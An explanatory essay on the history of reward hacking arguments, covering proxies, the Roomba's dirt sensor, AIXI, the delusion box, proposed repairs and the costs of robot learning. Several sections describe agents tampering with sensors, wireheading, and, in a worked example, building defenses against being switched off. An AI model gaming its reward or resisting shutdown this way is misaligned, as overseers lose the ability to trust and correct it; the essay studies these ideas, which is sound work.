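# Why early skeptics underestimated AI agents that learn to act in the open world

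## What it means for a machine to pursue a detected proxy

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward some result. The people who build one can seldom measure the result they actually want, so they use a proxy, something close to it that a machine can count. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (Rogero, 2026), gives everyday examples, such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. From the early 2000s, a small group of writers worried that a capable enough agent would increase its proxy in ways that defeated the purpose behind it, and would do real damage in homes, factories and computer networks.

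Before 2015, many programmers, roboticists and AI researchers thought such a machine was implausibly hard to build because it needed particular parts that engineers at the time lacked. Few of them disputed that a badly chosen measure gives bad results. This section therefore begins with the missing parts.

### Proxies and detectors

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a widely used textbook (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, such as wheels or a screen. By that definition, even a clock is a degenerate agent. In arguments about AI risk, "agent" usually has the narrower meaning of a system that chooses its own actions, one after another, to bring about some outcome.

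An early example in the chapter is a vacuum cleaner whose measure of success is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A footnote includes the warning that "you often get what you ask for." A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. The owner wants a clean floor, but that is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. This student textbook described a small version of the feared case two decades before most of the public argument.

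A proxy affects a machine only through a detector that measures it, such as a sensor, an image classifier or a program that grades answers. For the textbook vacuum, the proxy is the dirt collected, and the detector might be a scale under the dust bin. The proxy can fail to track the purpose, as when the vacuum collects more dirt but the floor gets no cleaner. The detector can also fail to track the proxy, as when somebody rests a brick on the scale. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both failures with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If designers score the robot by how much bleach it uses, which ordinarily rises with the cleaning done, it can pour bleach down the drain. If they score it for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes instead of cleaning.

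A crude proxy does not always mislead, though. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) makes the condition exact for a robot that chooses which rooms to clean. Write $J_{\text{true}}(S)$ for what cleaning a set of rooms $S$ is really worth, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(S)$ for the score it earns. The proxy is hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms for which

$$J_{\text{true}}(S_1) > J_{\text{true}}(S_2) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(S_1) < J_{\text{proxy}}(S_2).$$

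Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy just counts rooms. The attic and bedroom together then score 2 and the kitchen alone scores 1, although their real values are 2.5 and 3. If the kitchen were worth only 2, the proxy would not put any pair of choices in the wrong order. The same is true if the robot has time for only one room, because every choice then scores the same. So whether a proxy ranks choices wrongly depends partly on what the machine can do. Each new ability adds options to compare, and the proxy may rank any new pair in the wrong order.

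### From a score to an action

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error that makes actions more likely when they are followed by a higher score, called the reward. Training produces a policy, a learned rule that turns what the system observes into what it does. If a robot vacuum gets one point per gram of dirt it collects, its policy after many runs might include turning back whenever the last meter of floor was dirty, although no programmer wrote that rule.

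People often confused rewards with utility functions. A utility function is a formula that assigns a value to each possible state or history of the world. In Russell and Norvig's example of an automated taxi, it would set how much speed is worth giving up for safety. A reward comes from a detector after the fact, whereas a utility function applies to the state of the world whether or not a sensor reports it. An agent that acts on a utility function therefore needs some way to work out what that state is and what would change it.

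A world model is a system's internal means of predicting what its surroundings will do. Russell and Norvig divide the knowledge it needs into how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will be closer in a moment) and what the agent's own actions do (changing lanes leaves a gap behind). A taxi without a model can still follow a fixed rule, such as braking when the car ahead shows brake lights. But if it starts to rain, somebody has to rewrite that taxi's rules, whereas a taxi that plans with a model can update one fact about its brakes and change all the affected behavior at once.

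End-to-end learning trains a single system to turn raw input into action. In driving, the system takes in camera pixels and outputs steering commands. Older driving systems used separate hand-built stages to find the lane, plan a path and turn the wheel.

The last term, "open environment", means a setting whose states and possible actions nobody listed in advance. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in a closed environment, because the lighting never changes, only certain parts come past, and the robot can only accept or reject them. Taxi driving is open because there is no limit to the new combinations of circumstances a driver can meet. Russell and Norvig also point out that an environment doesn't have to be physical to be hard, which is probably more convincing now than it was in 1995. They include software agents that search online news among those with "rich, unlimited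 domains".

### The Roomba

The feared machine needs a detector, a way for the detector's score to shape its actions, and competence in an open environment. It must also keep pursuing a higher score after doing so stops serving the intended purpose.

The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, pursues a detected proxy in a limited sense. iRobot, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks founded with two former students in 1990, released it in 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's profile *Rodney Brooks*. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, a 2014 Robohub essay against fears of malevolent AI, Brooks called the Roomba perhaps the robot with the most volition and intention anywhere. When an acoustic sensor in its suction system picks up dirt banging around, the Roomba stops exploring and circles the spot until the noise falls below a preset threshold. It has no concept of a house and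 treats a person in its path like any other obstacle.

*Debris sensor for cleaning apparatus* (Landry, Cohen and Ozick, 2005), an iRobot patent, describes such a detector. Brushes throw debris against a small brass disk backed with piezoelectric material, which produces a voltage when it bends. The motors also shake the disk, sometimes harder than a fleck of crushed pepper does, so a filter suppresses the low frequencies typical of machinery (up to about 16 kilohertz) and passes the higher frequencies of an impact (above 30 kilohertz). When the filtered signal spikes above the background noise, the circuit stretches the spike from under ten microseconds to one millisecond, long enough for the controller to register it and count it as a debris strike.

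The Roomba's purpose is a clean home, its proxy is the dirt it picks up, and its detector registers things hitting a disk. As usual, these three can differ. Clean rice would presumably trigger the detector as well as grit does.

Within narrow limits, the strikes also affect how the robot moves. They can switch it into a spiral or steer it toward whichever side is producing more strikes. In one version that Landry and colleagues describe, the controller tracks whether strikes are rising or falling as the robot moves and adjusts its path accordingly. For a few seconds, the robot is pursuing a detected proxy by moving to increase it. But engineers wrote all of these behaviors and put them in read-only memory, so finding a lot of dirt one day doesn't change how the robot cleans the next.

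The Roomba's competence is harder to judge. A home is an open environment, and the Roomba copes when someone moves the furniture, but it does so by ignoring almost everything except floor, obstacles, drops and dirt. Its engineers gave it a fixed set of behaviors even though the environment is open. That was good engineering, and it is a large part of why nobody needs to fear the robot.

The Roomba most clearly lacks continued pursuit of its proxy. iRobot's help page for owners, *What Is Dirt Detect™ Technology?*, describes a robot that works on a dirty area until its sensors detect fewer particles there. A machine built to maximize particle strikes would instead have a reason to find more dirt, or make some, when the count fell. The Roomba cannot make dirt on purpose, so its score rarely diverges from the goal of cleaning. Its harmlessness has little to do with the quality of the proxy, which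 is poor.

### What the feared case adds

Suppose engineers replace the fixed rules with reinforcement learning and use the total number of strikes as the reward. In one run the robot bumps a plant stand, soil spills, and the reward jumps. Training then makes the robot more likely to bump plant stands. The robot can learn this without a concept of a plant or any ill will toward the plant's owner. In a single household this behavior is a nuisance, and the owner unplugs the robot.

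Designers could subtract points for toppled plants. Amodei and colleagues consider the same fix for a robot that knocks over a vase, but doubt that it scales, because there may be too many kinds of disruption to identify and penalize each one. Such penalties probably work well enough for one small robot in a living room, but they become less effective as the robot's options multiply.

A world model multiplies the ways a robot can exploit a reward for detecting dirt. The robot can predict that a pot it has never touched would spill soil, or that an open garden door would let in mud, without first discovering either by accident. If it also has an arm, or an online account that can order potting compost, and enough foresight to credit an action with dirt that arrives the next day, its highest-scoring plan may be to get more dirt onto the floor. Drumming on the detector's brass disk might score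 higher still. That would be wireheading, which means raising the score by tampering with the detector or the reward signal. Amodei and colleagues think wireheading is especially hard to rule out because any reward has to be computed somewhere physical, where an agent with enough reach can tamper with it.

People matter to a dirt-collecting robot's goal because they bring in mud and can switch the robot off. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends two general claims that apply here. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself stop a machine from pursuing dirt. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a wide range of final goals give an intelligent agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, including staying in operation,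 keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources. A robot whose goal is to collect dirt therefore has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't collect any while it is switched off.

Both claims describe what an agent would do if it had a goal of this kind and the intelligence to pursue it. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal. The argument also does not explain how engineers would get from a brass disk to an agent that plans about dirt, and most of the skeptics' objections were about that engineering.

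### AI in 2014, and who was arguing

In 2014 an engineer had fair reason to find talk of scheming machines premature, because the parts of such a machine existed only separately, if at all. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could classify pictures and help predict which component of a jet engine was about to fail. IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* three years earlier. DeepMind had a program that learned Atari games from the screen. Baxter, a factory robot from Brooks's later company, repeated whatever task a person had trained it on and could stop if the part slipped from its grip. Brooks wrote on Robohub that "no one is really trying" to connect Watson's kind of knowledge to a Roomba or a Baxter, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. The long-running Cyc project had collected millions of hand-written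 statements of common sense but had not produced a system with even a simple understanding of the world.

The worried side was a small group on the online forum LessWrong and in a few institutes, chiefly MIRI in California and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its sharpest critics included programmers on the same forum, roboticists like Brooks, and machine-learning researchers who had spent their careers watching systems fail at much easier tasks. The two sides often argued about different things, since the institutes reasoned about ideal agents and the engineers about what anyone could build.

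The feared machine must meet all four requirements, so a sound objection to any one of them would have been enough to rule it out. Between them, the skeptics challenged all four.

Some programmers accepted that software can raise a number in its own memory, but argued that nobody could write a goal that refers to things in the outside world, such as the dirt in a room. They were denying that any detector could tie a machine's goal to the world beyond the detector's own signal.

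Roboticists, including Brooks, argued that learning in the real world took too much time and human labor and broke too much hardware. They were denying that learning agents could be competent in an open environment.

Others expected AI to remain a tool that calculates and reports a plan but leaves the action to a person. On this view, AI might become excellent at detection and prediction, but its scores would affect the world only through human decisions.

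Critics conceded the most in the remaining objection. They accepted for the sake of argument that a machine could be capable, but denied that it would keep pursuing a crude target, such as smiling faces instead of happiness. They argued that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see what its designers had meant.

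## The argument that goals about the outside world could not be built

Warnings about AI often featured an imaginary machine that turns more and more of the world into paperclips because making them is its only goal. In 2012 a game developer who posted on LessWrong as Dmytry, and later as private_messaging, argued that nobody could build such a machine because nobody could write its goal. Any programmer can write code that raises a variable called "paperclips", but Dmytry argued that no one knew how to make the variable stand for physical paperclips.

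A program's only input from the world is sensor readings. It uses them to build a model, tests actions in the model, and picks the action whose predicted result scores highest. Because the scoring formula takes the contents of the model as its input, the word "paperclip" in the formula can only refer to some pattern of data. If faking the sensor readings or editing the formula would raise the score more easily than making paperclips, a good enough optimizer will do that instead. A machine that tears up cities to make real paperclips would therefore need an extra part that connects its formula to the outside world, and greater intelligence would not supply that part.

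That July, in the comments under *Should you try to do good work on LW?*, a post by cousin_it (2012), Dmytry argued that goals about the real world were very hard or perhaps impossible to define. The doomsday scenarios depended on such goals, Dmytry said, but useful work did not. A program could search for imaginary cures for imaginary diseases, and people could make sure the imaginary diseases matched real ones. Paul Christiano, later a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, answered that there was a visible path to systems with values over the real world. It was "full of difficulties", but wireheading looked like an approachable one. Dmytry objected that the path assumed an internal model that was both perfect and faster than the world it modeled. Another commenter, Viliam_Bur, pointed out a drawback of doing without such goals: if a program ignores whether its data are true, people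 have to catch every error, including those the program is capable of detecting.

### Two meanings of "utility"

*Practical tools and agents*, a LessWrong post from the same year, puts the argument in symbols. What engineers call a utility function is an ordinary mathematical function, and a solver looks for the input that makes it largest or smallest:

$$f(x) = h(g(x))$$

Here $x$ describes an action, $g$ computes the state of a simulated world after that action, and $h$ computes that state's value. The simplest example in the post is aiming a cannon in a vacuum. If the ball leaves at 100 meters per second and the target is 500 meters away on level ground, an elevation of about 14.7 degrees will hit it. That angle solves the equation whether or not a cannon exists, and it still does when a headwind makes a real ball fall short.

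According to the post, the utility functions in LessWrong arguments were different in that people stated them in ordinary language, about the real world, and relied on the listener to grasp the intent. A LessWrong commenter from the period similarly distinguished utility as economists use it, to predict what people will choose, from utility as a formula that takes in a description of the world. The commenter thought that a machine maximizing the formula hard enough would tamper with the formula's inputs. The commenter added that a maximizer in the economists' sense might be logically impossible if the machine is itself part of the world.

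The distinction is real, and writers on the worried side did switch between the two meanings. But the post also describes how engineers can build an agent, such as a self-driving car, by adding sensors, motors and a component that keeps the model up to date. The car's solver minimizes some mixture of risk, discomfort and time over paths in a simulator. This happens inside the computer, but the car still takes its passenger to a real address because its sensors keep correcting the simulated road to match the actual one. A goal defined inside a model can evidently steer events outside it. The objection is stronger for a machine that can interfere with the connection between its model and the world, which a car can't do.

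Dmytry's evidence about that kind of machine came from games. In *The AI design space near the FAI*, a draft from March 2012, Dmytry argues that if a chess program can change its own board-evaluation formula, "the chess AI will break itself." ("FAI" means "friendly AI", a machine built to share human values.) Dmytry makes the same claim about a theorem prover that can edit its axioms, and adds that nobody had ever built a counterexample.

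Whether the chess program breaks itself depends on which formula it uses to score future positions, though. Suppose its best ordinary move leads to a position worth 3, and one extra move replaces the evaluation formula with the constant 1,000. If the program uses whatever formula will be in place by then, the edit scores 1,000 and the program chooses it. If it uses its current formula, it predicts that it will play at random after the edit and lose, so the edit scores badly. Commenters on LessWrong gave much the same reply. They argued that switching to another utility function seldom scores well under the current one, and that a search through proofs doesn't include the option to "pick an easier theorem" unless somebody adds it.

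### AIXI and the paperclip counter

Much of the dispute was about AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeking agent. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* introduces it by way of an idealized chess computer, which could play perfectly by working through every sequence of moves. AIXI does something similar without knowing the rules of the game. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It then uses each program to predict what would follow from each course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Slightly simplified, it chooses

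$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\big(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m\big)$$

where $q$ runs over the programs that fit the observations, $\ell(q)$ is a program's length in bits, and $r_1$ to $r_m$ are the rewards that $q$ predicts if the agent follows plan $a$. A program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. No real computer can carry out the sum, since there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Researchers have built a rough approximation that plays Pac-Man and other simple games.

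The agent in this formula receives its rewards as part of its input. This was a problem for a story that LessWrong users discussed in 2011, in which AIXI has the job of making paperclips. One commenter objected that AIXI would maximize only a string of input bits and, with enough intelligence, could cut the wire from the 3D printer and attach a tiny machine that always signals a win. The commenter then asked whether anyone knew how to make AIXI, or any other AI, act on the actual number of paperclips.

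The replies were not very reassuring. One person proposed that the agent maximize utility itself, rather than the output of a component that computes it, but admitted to not knowing how to program that. Another suggested a rule against interfering with the input, so that the agent could not make the world look better than it was. A third answered that the agent could build a second machine to interfere with the input for it.

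What the commenters wanted is at least easy to write down. Let $s$ be a possible state of the factory after an action, including both the paperclips in the bin and the number on the counter, and let $P(s \mid a)$ be the probability that the agent's model gives to that state if it takes action $a$. A reward maximizer and a utility maximizer then value the action as

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, r(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

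where $r(s)$ is what the counter shows and $u(s)$ is how many paperclips are in the bin. Suppose that the wire-bending machine makes 100 paperclips but has a 10% chance of jamming and making none, and that an attempt to jam the counter at its maximum of 1,000 works half the time and otherwise leaves it at zero.

| Action | Value to the reward maximizer (expected reading) | Value to the utility maximizer (expected paperclips) |
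|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 90 | 90 |
| Alter the sensor | 500 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The reward maximizer alters the sensor and the utility maximizer makes paperclips, although both do all their calculating internally, using the same model of the same factory. The utility maximizer predicts that the counter would read 1,000 after successful tampering, but its formula does not include the reading. So a program that can compute only with its own model will not necessarily settle for falsifying its sensor readings.

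Dmytry's argument is stronger against the function $u$. A programmer has to write code that finds the paperclips in a model the agent has learned, whatever form that model takes. If the programmer instead counts whatever the counter has registered as a paperclip, the last column of the table becomes a copy of the one before it. The task is even harder for AIXI, because its model is a weighted mixture of programs. Another commenter in the 2011 discussion said that one would have to teach AIXI what a paperclip is in every mathematically possible world, or somehow single out ours.

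### The delusion box

AIXI was an awkward example because it stands outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside the game's world, whereas Emmy is inside her environment and made of the same pieces as everything else in it. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but a machine that can rewire its own sensors is in Emmy's position. One LessWrong commenter complained that arguments about AIXI swapping its input wires had departed from the mathematics, since the formalism has no explicit option for doing so.

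In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau put a "delusion box" between an AIXI-like agent and its surroundings. At each step, the agent sends out an action and a small program. The surroundings produce a true observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The agent can therefore choose what it sees, and it sees the true observation only if its program leaves that observation unchanged.

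The term "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let a rat press a bar that sent current into the reward center of its brain. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to that experiment for agents that learn from reward, because in both cases the subject's own action raises the reward it observes.

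Ring and Orseau worked out on paper how four idealized agents would use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the largest possible reward. The goal-seeking agent gets no reward signal. It scores a point when its history of observations shows that it has reached some goal, and the sooner the better, so it programs the box to show success. The prediction-seeking agent scores when it correctly guesses its next observation, which is trivial once the box always returns the same thing. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it scores by ruling out wrong theories of its environment and can learn nothing about the environment from observations it programmed itself.

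The goal-seeking agent matters most for the paperclip argument. Its designers replaced the reward with a goal, as the LessWrong commenters recommended, but it deludes itself anyway because it uses its observations to judge whether it has met the goal. This supports a good part of what Dmytry believed, because a goal stated in terms of what the sensors report gives a capable agent a reason to corrupt the sensors.

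Hutter was slow to accept this. In talks up to about 2010, he argued that AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward because the long-run payoff would be poor, which is the reason many people avoid drugs. But an agent that has secured its own reward signal loses nothing that counts in its formula, unlike a person on drugs, who loses health and work. By 2020, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, treated AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" as settled, and as the reason nobody could make it carry out arbitrary tasks.

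### Proposed repairs

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts from the same diagnosis. An agent that depends on people for its rewards has a reason to replace them with something that pays out more reliably. Dewey's alternative is a value learner, which does not know its utility function and treats experience as evidence about it. It scores a possible future $h$ by averaging over the candidates:

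$$V(h) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

If the agent thinks it 80% likely that its owners want paperclips and 20% likely that they want staples, and each item is worth 1 to owners who want it, then 100 paperclips have an expected value of 80 and 100 staples have an expected value of 20. Jamming a counter adds no expected value unless the agent's rules of evidence allow a jammed counter to change its estimate of what the owners want. The design therefore depends entirely on those rules, $P(U \mid h)$, which the designers have to supply.

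When Tyler (2011) posted Dewey's abstract to an online discussion group, Curt Welch replied that Dewey was describing reinforcement-learning machines without using the name. Welch agreed that reward maximizers would end up wireheading, but did not see how any intelligence could avoid it.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) is closer to the calculation in the table. The agent infers a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done, then computes utility from the state of the model rather than from the observations. Turning on the delusion box would change what the agent observes without improving the modeled state it scores, and would also make the model less accurate. Hibbard worked through examples in which such agents choose not to delude themselves. These agents need some prior knowledge of their environment, because the designer must describe what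 to value before the agent has learned its model, and the agent must then match that description to something in the model. Hibbard accepted that this cannot work in every environment, but expected it to work for machines that people design to act in the physical world.

The LessWrong post *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* drops observations from the utility function altogether. It defines utility over the program the world runs on and the agent's actions, because everything that happens depends on those two things. It also explains that penalizing suspicious actions is a poor substitute, since the agent would exploit any flaw in its instructions and the penalty would therefore have to be perfect. The proposal is mathematically neat, but it faces the purest form of the problem of defining a paperclip in every possible world.

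Tom Everitt and Hutter returned to reward signals in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their agent uses rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, much as Dewey's does, and may take only actions that keep two sets of its beliefs consistent:

$$B(r \mid s, a) = C(r \mid s)$$

The left side is the probability the agent assigns to receiving reward $r$ in state $s$ after action $a$, given how its sensor works. The right side is the probability it assigns to $r$ being the true value of that state, given what it believes about the utility function. In the factory, suppose the agent is sure that an empty bin is worth zero. It predicts that a jammed counter would report 1,000 for an empty bin, so the two sides differ and the rule excludes jamming the counter. Nobody has to list the forms that tampering can take. But the rule assumes that the agent starts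 with sound beliefs about its sensor and the range of things its owners might value.

These designs answer the claim that a goal about the outside world is incoherent or impossible in principle, but they do much less to answer the claim that one could not be built in practice. Each describes an idealized agent and leaves the designer to supply one hard piece, either the rules of evidence, the description to match against a learned model, or the initial beliefs. An engineer in 2016 who had read all four still could not have given a machine the goal of making real paperclips.

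Training might also produce a goal that nobody had typed in, and Dmytry gave a good example in a later LessWrong exchange. An operator rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it chalks a prime number on a blackboard. The robot learns to predict reward from what is on the board, and it plans by looking for arm movements that put more primes there. If it considers pressing the button itself, its learned formula predicts no reward from that plan, because the plan adds no primes. Dmytry therefore distinguished the reinforcement learning algorithm from the algorithm it builds.

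The other participant replied that the training does not stop. A robot that explores will eventually bump the button and receive the reward, and training will strengthen whatever the arm just did. Dmytry granted this but answered that the robot could not foresee it, and that the step from chalking primes to pressing the button was very large. Both accounts are coherent, and it would take experiments on trained agents to decide between them. Either way, the example weakens the original argument, because a robot that plans to get primes onto a real blackboard instead of pressing the button has a goal about the outside world that no philosopher had to define.

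### Whether a wireheading machine would be harmless

The skeptics found wireheading reassuring. *The AI design space near the FAI* lists it among the ways a self-improving AI might fail before it could hurt anyone, and other commenters imagined a machine that would lose its motivation once it had "adjusted" itself.

Some people who were worried about advanced AI partly agreed. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain that by an advanced AI's goals they mean those of a future design with a utility function over states of affairs, not those of "today's reinforcement learning agents". They wrote that a reinforcement learning agent might wirehead, and might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Luke Muehlhauser was then running the institute that became MIRI, so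 this was close to an official position. Their case therefore depended on a utility function that Dmytry said nobody could write, and it set aside reinforcement learning, the one method engineers already had for making a score shape behavior.

The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, from the year before, treats the agent's own code as part of the environment, which can alter it. They define a survival agent, whose only task is to keep its code intact, and find that under reasonable conditions the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like it. Once the delusion box is set to maximum reward, the agent can't raise its reward at any given moment, but its actions can still affect how long it keeps receiving that reward.

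An agent that tampers with its reward can have a strong incentive to protect itself. Suppose tampering gives it the maximum reward of 1 every hour, and each hour there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off. It can expect a total of about 100. Suppose also that it could cut the hourly risk to 0.1% by spending 20 hours on defenses, during which it gets no reward. It has about an 82% chance of lasting those 20 hours and could then expect about 1,000, so building the defenses raises its expected total to roughly 820. An agent that maximizes the simple sum of its future reward will therefore build them. Commenters on LessWrong argued similarly that a wireheaded AIXI that learned of an asteroid on course to hit its computer would have reason to deflect it, and the same reason to stop a person who planned to unplug it. The laboratory rats also acted to get their reward, and would cross an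 electrified grid to reach the lever.

Dmytry answered that an agent that can alter its reward has no reason to stop at the button. It could set the processor pin that the button controls, then the memory cells behind the pin, then the logic that reads those cells, until nothing was left that maximized anything, including how long the agent existed. That could well happen to a carelessly built machine, but it depends on the same design detail as the chess program. An agent that judges each edit by how much reward its present formula would count afterward will not alter the parts that do the counting.

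So a wireheading agent is harmless only under further conditions, for example if it gives no weight to rewards beyond the next few minutes, has no model of the hardware it runs on, or is too weak to act against a threat it can predict. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an attempt to create such conditions. Its agent shares a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes reward only until the end of the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. Power over the outside world could therefore increase only later rewards, which the agent does not try to maximize.

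## The argument that learning in the real world cost too much

Most roboticists doubted that trial and error on real equipment could make a machine competent in a home or a city. They accepted that a machine could have goals about the outside world. A robot that balances a pole gets its score from the angle of a real pole, and nobody has to define "pole" for it.

Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013) grouped the difficulties into four "curses" in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*. They were not trying to disparage the field. Two of them had taught a robot arm to play ball-in-a-cup, and their survey describes dozens of robots that learned something useful.

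### Too many situations to try

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in 1957. A dimension here is any quantity the robot has to keep track of, such as the angle of its elbow. If the robot distinguishes ten levels of each quantity, then $n$ quantities give

$$N = 10^n$$

possible states. Three dimensions make a thousand states and ten dimensions make ten billion. A robot that visited each of the ten billion once, at ten a second, would need a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

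Ten dimensions is few for a robot. Kober and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven joints that paddles a ball on an elastic string. Its state includes an angle and a velocity for each joint, plus the ball's position and velocity in three directions, which makes 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 dimensions. At the same ten levels per dimension and ten visits a second, reaching every state once would take about 317 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe. The robot would need even longer to learn what different motor commands do in each state, because each command has seven dimensions.

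Pictures have far more dimensions than robot arms, yet by 2013 machines could learn to classify them by supervised learning, which is training on examples that come with the right answer. Supervised learning copes with many dimensions by looking for the best rule within a limited family of rules. Kober and colleagues thought this was much harder to do in reinforcement learning, because a robot has to collect data from all over the space of states to be sure that it has found the best possible behavior. The 317 billion years is the time needed for that certainty. But hardly anyone needs the best possible way to paddle a ball, and a robot might find an adequate way in far less time.

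Engineers usually dealt with the problem by hiding dimensions from the learner. For instance, the learner could choose how the racket moved while a hand-built controller worked out the joint movements. In the experience of Kober and colleagues, this severely limited how dynamically the robot could move.

### Trials that need a person

When a pole-balancing robot fails, somebody has to put the pole back. If each attempt and reset took 30 seconds, a million attempts would take almost a year of work around the clock. A mechanism can reset the pole, but nothing can make it fall faster. A robot that plays table tennis cannot even repeat a trial exactly, because the ball never arrives in quite the same way twice.

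The robot also changes while it learns. Gears wear and motors warm up, so a movement that worked in the morning may miss in the afternoon, and a change in the light can affect the camera's images. Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown, which does no harm in a board game but can cause expensive damage when the learner is flying a real helicopter.

Timing is also a problem. Most robots take new commands 500 to 3,000 times a second, and a robot in mid-swing cannot pause to compute the next one. Motors and gearboxes respond late, so a command may take effect only several steps later. Engineers can account for this delay by including recent commands in the state. But for the paddling arm, each added command brings seven more dimensions, which at ten levels each multiplies the number of states by ten million.

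### What a simulator leaves out

In a simulator, a robot can drop a pole repeatedly at no expense, but small errors in the simulator compound. If each step enlarges an error by 5%, a discrepancy of one millimeter grows to about 13 centimeters in a hundred steps. The roboticist Christopher Atkeson found that a robot that had learned to swing up a pendulum with an imprecise model could not swing up the real one unless the learned behavior changed a great deal. Kober and colleagues could list only a few policies that had been transferred directly from simulator to robot and still performed well, on tasks such as getting through a maze, avoiding obstacles, walking on several legs and playing very basic soccer.

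Learning algorithms also exploit a simulator's mistakes when that raises their score. If the simulated floor has slightly too much grip, the robot may learn a gait that depends on it and then fall over in the laboratory. Roboticists called this simulation bias. It is a form of reward hacking, but in 2013 it was mainly a reason why learning robots performed poorly, because a trick that depended on a flaw in the simulator didn't work outside it.

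Simulations sometimes made a task look harder than it was. In ball paddling, for example, simulations with detailed models of friction, air drag and the string suggested that the bounce off the racket would be very hard to control. On the real robot, the elastic string kept pulling the ball back, and the task was fairly forgiving. Kober and colleagues concluded that policies often transfer well when a task tends to stabilize itself, and poorly when it needs constant correction, as balancing a pole does. Adding a little random noise to the simulation also helped, because policies that worked only under one exact set of conditions no longer scored well.

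### Rewards that taught the wrong thing

A table tennis robot rewarded only for winning matches might wear out before it won one, and it can't learn from a reward that never varies. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, but each addition can go wrong. A reward for hitting the ball hard can lead the robot to damage itself. If an arm meant to bounce a ball on a racket is rewarded for how close the ball comes to a target height, it may lift the racket with the ball resting on it.

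Ball-in-a-cup went wrong in the same way. The robot holds a cup with a ball hanging from it on a 40-centimeter string, and has to toss the ball up and catch it. Kober and Peters first rewarded the arm for the smallest distance between ball and cup, and it learned to knock the ball against the cup from below or from the side. They then rewarded it only at the moment when the ball passed the height of the rim on its way down:

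$$r = \exp\!\left(-100\,\big[(x_c - x_b)^2 + (y_c - y_b)^2\big]\right)$$

Here $(x_c, y_c)$ and $(x_b, y_b)$ are the horizontal positions of the cup and the ball. If the distances are in meters, the reward is 1 when the ball comes down on the center of the cup, 0.78 when it is five centimeters away, and 0.02 when it is 20 centimeters away. The reward is zero if the ball never rises above the rim, so the arm could not learn from scratch, and a person had to guide it through the motion first. When the arm imitated that motion, the ball missed by several centimeters, but after about 75 rounds of learning it regularly went in.

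This task has 20 state dimensions and seven action dimensions, the same as ball paddling, and the arm learned it without visiting anywhere near $10^{20}$ states. Other researchers had a robot learn to balance a pole on a moving cart with less than 20 seconds of real experience. The cart and pole have four dimensions (a position, an angle and their two velocities), so even visiting the ten thousand coarse states would have taken about 17 minutes. The robot needed less time because it built a model of its own motion, including the uncertainty of each prediction, and practiced in the model.

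The arithmetic of exhaustive search does not show that learning was impossible, but even the successes took considerable human effort. Kober and colleagues wrote that naive use of reinforcement learning in robotics was likely to be "doomed to failure". They credited the successes to compact representations, approximate models and prior knowledge. For ball-in-a-cup, people supplied the demonstration, a well-chosen mathematical form for the movement, and a reward they had already had to rewrite. A robot that had mastered the game still could not pour a glass of water. In an open environment, someone would have to repeat that work for every new task, unless the machine could get its prior knowledge from another source. I think this is the engineers' best argument, but it depends on there being no such source.

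### Brooks on intent and understanding

Brooks did not believe such a source existed in 2014. In his Robohub essay, he granted that deep learning could find a category that matches the cats in a set of videos. But he argued that such a system still would not know what a cat is, or that cats and dogs are much more alike than either is like a salamander. It could not explain how it knew something, or work out what would follow if that knowledge were false. Deep learning also did not give a machine "intent" or any overarching goals.

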